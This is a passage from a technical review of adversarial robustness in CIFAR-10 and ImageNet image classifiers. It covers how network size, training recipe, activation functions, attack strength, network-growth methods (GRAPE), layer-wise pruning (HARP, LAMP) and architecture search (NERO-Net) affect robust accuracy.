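The benefit of extra size also depends on the recipe when depth and width grow together. The gap in AutoAttack accuracy between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 was smallest under the baseline of Huang, Lu and colleagues, larger under Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix recipe, and largest under Gowal and colleagues' final recipe with extra images.

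| Recipe | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline TRADES | 51.66% | 52.80% | 1.14 | 2.4% |
| CutMix, no extra data | 57.50% | 60.07% | 2.57 | 6.0% |
| Final recipe with extra images | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.08 | 8.3% |

The same increase in size produced nearly three times the gain in the last row as in the first. Extra data can't explain most of the change, since the gain was already 2.57 points without it. CutMix isn't necessary either, because Rebuffi and colleagues measured a gain of 2.73 points with ordinary padding and cropping, although they used the attack mixture. The stronger recipes all use weight averaging, unlike the baseline, and Gowal and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 in the baseline. Either change could help a large network use its capacity without overfitting, but none of these experiments isolates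 their effects.

Changing the training recipe raised scores more than increasing network size did, even where size helped most. Moving from the baseline to the CutMix recipe raised WRN-28-10 by 5.8 points and WRN-70-16 by 7.3. WRN-28-10 with CutMix scored 4.7 points higher than WRN-70-16 with the baseline recipe, with one seventh of the parameters.

The effect of the learning-rate schedule also varies with network size, though less strongly. With extra data, the cosine schedule lowered WRN-28-10's score by 0.54 points but raised that of WRN-70-16 with weight averaging by 0.24. Both differences are small, but the schedule that worked better on the small network would have been slightly worse for the large one.

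### Smooth activation functions

Whether a smooth activation function helps also depends on the function and on the training data. Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU improved WRN-28-10 both with and without extra images. GELU, which has a similar shape, improved it by 0.96 points with the extra images but made it 0.14 points worse without them, and Softplus made it worse in both cases.

Pang and colleagues found that, with the plain loss, Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.51 points on WRN-34-10 and 0.38 on WRN-34-20. With TRADES and running statistics, it raised accuracy by 0.08 points on WRN-34-10 and lowered it by 0.18 on WRN-34-20. They saw a clearer benefit on the much smaller ResNet-18, and suggest that smooth activations help small networks more.

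Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that the settings in earlier comparisons had favoured some activation functions, so they chose the best of three weight-decay values for each function. They found that smooth functions worked well only when weight decay excluded the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. After this tuning, ReLU still beat the smooth functions in most combinations of network size and dataset under the baseline recipe. Under a longer recipe with weight averaging, SiLU gave a meaningful improvement on CIFAR-10.

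Of these experiments, this one treats the problem most carefully because each option got settings that suited it, but the answer still depended on the training recipe.

### Recipes that look strong under weak attacks

Some training recipes mainly make weaker attacks fail, so a ranking can reverse under stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues' MART network, a WRN-70-16, fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under a mixture of stronger attacks. Their TRADES version scored 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the mixture. The MART network is therefore about 4 points ahead under PGD but more than 5 points behind under the mixture. The two PGD tests used different numbers of steps, but that is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

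Changing the loss inside the training attack can also make a network more resistant to one attack but less robust overall. Gowal and colleagues replaced cross-entropy there with the margin loss, which is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. On WRN-28-10, this raised accuracy from 53.87% to 54.72% under a PGD-40 test that used the margin loss, but lowered it from 50.80% to 48.79% under the mixture.

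Saving computation during training can cause a milder version of the problem. One method stops the attack on a training image soon after it succeeds. Pang and colleagues found that this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to as much as 86.56%. The network's accuracy fell by only 0.36 points under PGD-10, but by 2.47 points under AutoAttack.

The choice of attack can also distort a comparison of model sizes. With the plain loss, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that WRN-70-16 beat WRN-28-10 by 1.68 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 0.45 under a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack. The second result may be a misprint or a bad set of runs, because the intermediate WRN-46-14 scored 2.4 points higher than WRN-70-16 under that attack. AutoAttack scores would have helped to show which, but the paper gives them only for TRADES.

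Weak attacks also affect the choice of checkpoint. If a recipe makes PGD fail at some point in training, selection by PGD accuracy will tend to favor the checkpoint where PGD fails most. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend stronger attacks on the validation images as well as on the test set.

### Separating shape from recipe

A better experiment would train several network shapes with each of several recipes and tune every combination. WRN-28-20, WRN-46-15, WRN-34-R and WRN-A3 would suit it because each needs about 20 billion multiply-adds. The first two differ in depth and width but have equal parameter counts. The other two have small last stages and about half as many parameters. Each network would be trained separately with the baseline TRADES recipe and with a stronger one that includes weight averaging and CutMix.

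Within each recipe, every shape should get the same number of tuning runs. The results above suggest tuning at least the penalty weight and the weight decay. Three values of each would give nine settings for each of the eight combinations of shape and recipe, or 72 runs. The best of nine noisy scores is likely to overestimate how well that setting performs, so each winning setting would need to be retrained with new random seeds. Five seeds per combination would add 40 runs.

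If the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 points, as for WRN-28-10 in the grid, the difference between two shapes would have a standard error of about 0.16 points, and a 1-point depth effect would be easy to detect. Testing whether that effect changes with the recipe is harder because it means subtracting one difference from another, which would raise the standard error to 0.22 points. The effect would have to change by about half a point to be detectable.

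The 112 runs are fewer than the 150 or more networks that Gowal and colleagues trained. They report five hours of training for networks of this size, so the runs would take about 23 days on their hardware, and the longer recipe would add to that. The tuning would also need more validation images than the 1,024 they used. Setting aside 5,000 would cut the standard error of a score near 50% from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it would remove a tenth of the training set.

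Wu and colleagues reduce the tuning with a method called Width Adjusted Regularization. It first finds a good λ on a very thin network and records the ratio between the two loss terms at the end of training. It then adjusts λ as a wider network trains to keep that ratio about the same. For WRN-34-10, the method settled at λ = 16.4 and took 50 GPU hours instead of 192. The network scored 56.46% under PGD-20, compared with 56.43% for the best of six hand-picked values. Under AutoAttack it scored 54.73%, higher than Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-20, which has four times as many parameters. Wu and colleagues tested the method only on networks of different widths, so it would need checking on deeper networks and on those with uneven stages.

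The results should include each shape's scores both under a common recipe and after tuning. A shape that leads only under the common recipe may just suit those settings. One that leads only after tuning could still be useful, but its advantage depends on a search that most users won't repeat.

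## Methods that learn where capacity should sit

Researchers chose the shapes compared so far by hand, either one at a time or from a grid. Other methods set each layer's capacity during training or through an automatic search. Some start with a thin network and add channels, while pruning methods start with a large trained network and remove weights. If these methods also produced a small last stage, they would support the result Huang and colleagues found with hand-chosen shapes. But the last stage usually starts with most of the weights, so any method that removes weights will take many of them from there, whether or not this helps robustness.

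### How GRAPE grows a network

*GRAPE* adversarially trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and widens it as training proceeds. The network has eight residual blocks in four stages, each with two convolutions. Only a block's hidden width grows, meaning the number of channels between those convolutions. Hidden widths start at a quarter of their standard values, which gives 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels in the four stages. The method then repeats these steps:

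1. Train with PGD for a fixed number of epochs.
2. Attack a batch of images and average each block's output channels over the feature map. Each block now has a matrix with one row per image and one column per channel. Subtract the mean of each column.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values and divide them by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).
4. Divide each block's effective rank by its hidden width.
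5. Widen the block with the highest score by a factor of 4^(1/10), or about 15%. Ten such steps restore a block's standard width.

The effective rank estimates how many independent directions the features use. It is 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and about 1.75 if only two are nonzero and one is three times the other. A high score means that a block's output varies in many directions for each hidden channel, which the paper interprets as a need for more capacity.

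New channels get random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding them does not initially change the function the network computes. Training then adjusts the new weights.

The baselines help separate the effects of some of the method's parts. Stabilisation is an extra loss term that smooths the loss around the current weights, with more emphasis on images that are easy to attack. Multiply-adds and parameter counts are relative to the standard ResNet-18.

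| Method | Multiply-adds | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed ResNet-18, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in a fixed order, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, stabilised (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE scored 5.24 points higher than the fixed network, but stabilisation alone accounts for 4.35 of those points. Growing the blocks in a fixed order until they formed an ordinary ResNet-18 added 0.47, and using the score to choose where to grow added the last 0.42. Each method has only one reported result, so both smaller gains could be due to chance.

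Without stabilisation, guided growth gained 1.58 points over the fixed network. Training the final shape from the start would show how much of the gain comes from the shape itself, but the paper does not include that run. It reports no AutoAttack scores, and it matches computation only for the finished network's forward pass, not for training.

### Did GRAPE shrink the last stage?

The paper gives the final allocation only as a plot of channel ratios for the eight blocks and describes it as non-uniform. However, the totals in the table show that the last stage became narrower.

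In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the last stage accounts for 75% of the 11.2 million parameters and 24% of the 0.56 billion multiply-adds. GRAPE cut parameters by 21.4% while computation rose by 0.9%. Even if the blocks in stages 2 and 3 had never grown beyond a quarter of their standard width, the last stage's hidden width would have to be about 8% below standard to give those totals. If only the first and last stages differed from the standard network, the last would be about 29% narrower and the first about 29% wider.

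This change is in the same direction as the hand-made designs, but the cut is probably much smaller than the 60% that Huang and colleagues chose. It leaves the last stage's output at 512 channels, while their design narrowed the output too.

The scoring rule may have favoured this result for reasons unrelated to robustness. The rule subtracts the mean, so the effective rank can't exceed the number of images in the batch minus one. With a batch of 128, a last-stage block would start with a score of at most 127/128, or about 0.99. A first-stage block has 64 output channels and 16 hidden ones, so its score could be as high as 4. A larger batch would remove this cap, but features near the classifier may still vary mostly in the few directions that separate ten classes. That would give the last stage a low score even if extra channels there improved robustness.

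GRAPE gives weak support for a smaller last stage. Its guided network had a narrower last stage without losing PGD-20 accuracy, but the results don't show that the narrowing caused any of the gain.

### Pruning with a separate rate for each layer

Pruning usually starts with a trained network, sets some of its weights to zero, and then trains the remaining weights further. A uniform method keeps the same share of weights in every layer. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) introduced HARP, which learns a separate share for each layer and an importance score for each weight. In a layer whose share is 2%, HARP keeps the 2% of weights with the highest scores.

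HARP trains the shares and scores together on adversarial images, using the loss

robust loss + γ · max( weights kept / weights allowed − 1, 0 )

The second term penalises the network only while it has too many weights. HARP starts by keeping 10% of every layer and raises γ in small steps until the network meets the target. Choosing whether to keep a weight is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so HARP passes the gradient through that step as if it weren't there. Pruning takes 20 epochs, and further training takes 100.

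On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger pruned ResNet-18 and VGG16, a plain convolutional network with 13 convolution layers and three fully connected layers. They compared HARP with HYDRA, which also learns importance scores but prunes every layer at the same rate. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy before pruning and after removing 99% of the weights.

| Network and training loss | Before pruning | HYDRA | HARP |
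|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain loss | 45.30% | 40.89% | 45.58% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.48% | 41.99% | 45.53% |
| VGG16, plain loss | 42.12% | 36.15% | 42.48% |
| VGG16, TRADES | 45.09% | 35.67% | 42.65% |

HARP's advantage comes partly from the layer rates. On VGG16 with the plain loss, learning only the rates gave 46.74% accuracy under PGD-10, while learning only the importance scores at a uniform rate gave 39.80%. Learning both gave 48.71%. At 99.9% sparsity, learning only the scores did better than learning only the rates, with 34.03% against 28.02%.

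### Which layers keep their weights

In VGG16, HARP pruned the first six convolution layers and the final classification layer more lightly than the layers between them, which include every convolution layer in the last two groups. It pruned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in a similar way, keeping more weights in the early layers and the final classifier than two simpler rules did.

Most of this follows from the target of keeping 1% of the weights. VGG16 has 14.7 million convolution weights, with 1.14 million in the first six layers and 13.6 million in the other seven, so the target leaves about 147,000. Even if HARP removed everything from the first six layers, it would still have to remove about 98.9% of the weights in the other seven. It can keep at most about 13% of the weights in the first six layers, so although it keeps a larger share of them than of the later weights, it still removes most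 of them.

HARP's allocation of the remaining 147,000 weights is more informative, because it could have put nearly all of them in late layers. But a limit on weights alone favours early layers, as it did in the hand-made comparisons at equal parameter count, because VGG16 applies each weight at 1,024 positions in its first two layers and at four in its last three convolution layers.

Very small layers also need protection at extreme sparsity. At 99.9% sparsity, BCS-P, a method that samples which connections to keep during training, pruned VGG16's layers at nearly uniform rates and left only two of the 1,728 weights in the first layer. The network then classified images no better than chance. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the collapse to that layer, since the rest of the network gets all its input through it.

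Zhao and Wressnegger found that layer-specific pruning rates also worked much better than uniform ones in normally trained networks at high sparsity, so the need for uneven rates is not specific to robust networks.

The channel-pruning experiments with HARP could have avoided the bias towards early layers, because in them HARP removes whole channels to meet a target for multiply-adds instead of weights. VGG16's last three convolution layers hold 48% of the convolution weights but account for only 9% of the computation, so narrowing them brings little benefit unless they are unimportant for accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger report the accuracy of these networks but not how many channels each layer kept.

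HARP is therefore only weak evidence for a smaller last stage. It shows that robust networks can lose most of their late weights, sometimes with almost no loss in performance. It doesn't show that removing those weights improves robustness, which was the surprising part of Huang and colleagues' result. The two gains in the table are about 0.3 points, and the networks trained with TRADES lost 2.4 and 4.0 points. Pruning individual weights also leaves the number of channels unchanged, so even a heavily pruned stage is as wide as before.

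### Other pruning rules

On CIFAR-10, rules that ignore adversarial images often come close to HARP, which suggests that robustness does not require one particular allocation. LAMP sets the layer rates from the sizes of the weights alone. At 99% sparsity on ResNet-18, HYDRA with LAMP's rates scored 50.07% under PGD-10, compared with 50.36% for HARP. At 99.9% on VGG16, LAMP kept more weights in the middle layers than HARP did, yet it trailed by only 1.35 points.

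*Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark, found that removing the smallest weights at LAMP's rates often beat more complex methods. It also found that HARP was the most robust for small perturbations and HYDRA for larger ones. The ranking of allocations may therefore depend on the perturbation limit.

The allocation made more difference on ImageNet. At 99% sparsity, using LAMP's pruning rates in HYDRA lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 10.01% to 7.78%, while HARP reached 11.24%. HARP's allocation, which favors early layers and the classifier, may suit this ResNet-50 better, but HARP also learned its scores and rates together, which could explain some of the difference.

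In an earlier paper, *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning*, Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger (2022) used reinforcement learning to set the rates. Their agent visits the layers in order and chooses how much of each to keep. After each complete pass, its reward is the pruned network's clean accuracy plus its accuracy under PGD, measured on validation images. The search takes 100 random passes followed by 300 guided ones.

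The uneven rates helped most when channels were removed. In a WRN-28-4 with half its channels left, they raised PGD-20 accuracy from 41.82% to 47.23% for HYDRA and from 45.41% to 47.35% for Robust-ADMM, both of which normally use uniform rates. These gains support uneven allocation, but they don't show whether a smaller last stage helps, because the scores don't indicate which layers kept their channels.

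Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, instead measure how much the adversarial loss rises when they disturb one layer's weights. They prune the least sensitive layers most and track the reduction in multiply-adds, which avoids the direct incentive to remove late weights. How much of the last stage is pruned can't be known in advance, because it depends on the measured sensitivities. Bai and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing which weights to remove from a ResNet-50, including choosing at random, and found little difference after further training. The amount removed from each layer is therefore more promising to optimise than the choice of weights.

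### Searching without adversarial training

GRAPE and the pruning methods all use adversarial training, so they can't show whether an architecture is robust without it. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) makes the same objection to studies of hand-designed architectures. Its evolutionary search trains each candidate without adversarial training, then tests it against adversarial attacks.

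Each of five runs evaluated 400 networks over 100 generations, starting from an architecture that an earlier search, NSGA-Net, had found. In every generation, random changes to the best network produced four new candidates. These could differ in their layers, connections and training settings, and each trained for 10 to 30 minutes. The search first selected for clean accuracy alone, then for

F = 17CA / (C + 16A)

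where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM, a one-step attack. Near the winning network, a point of clean accuracy raises F about 2.3 times as much as a point of A. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because stronger attacks would reduce nearly every candidate to zero and leave nothing to select for.

They then trained the winner and the NSGA-Net model ten times each, both normally and with PGD-7. The robust accuracies below are shares of all test images, calculated from their results at a limit of 8/255.

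| | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.37 million | 26.72 million |
| Normal training, clean | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Normal training, FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Normal training, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training, PGD-20 | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

Architecture alone helped against the attack used in the search, but the benefit disappeared under PGD-20. After adversarial training, the evolved network was about 6 points less robust than the one it started from, despite having eight times the parameters. It did better when the attack limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

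The reversal may be partly because the search rewarded any architecture that made a single-step gradient attack fail, and this does not necessarily help against an attack that takes many steps. Valentim and colleagues say it is unclear whether the best architecture under normal training is also the best under adversarial training.

The training recipe is another possible cause. Both networks used the same adversarial settings, which Valentim and colleagues suggest may suit smaller models better. The weight decay was 0.0001, a value that lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy by several points in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

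The NERO-Net results are not evidence for or against a smaller last stage. The network's connections skip across changes in resolution, so it has no clear counterpart to the three stages of a WideResNet. It also has four fully connected layers before the classifier, and the search never varied the size of one part while holding the others fixed.
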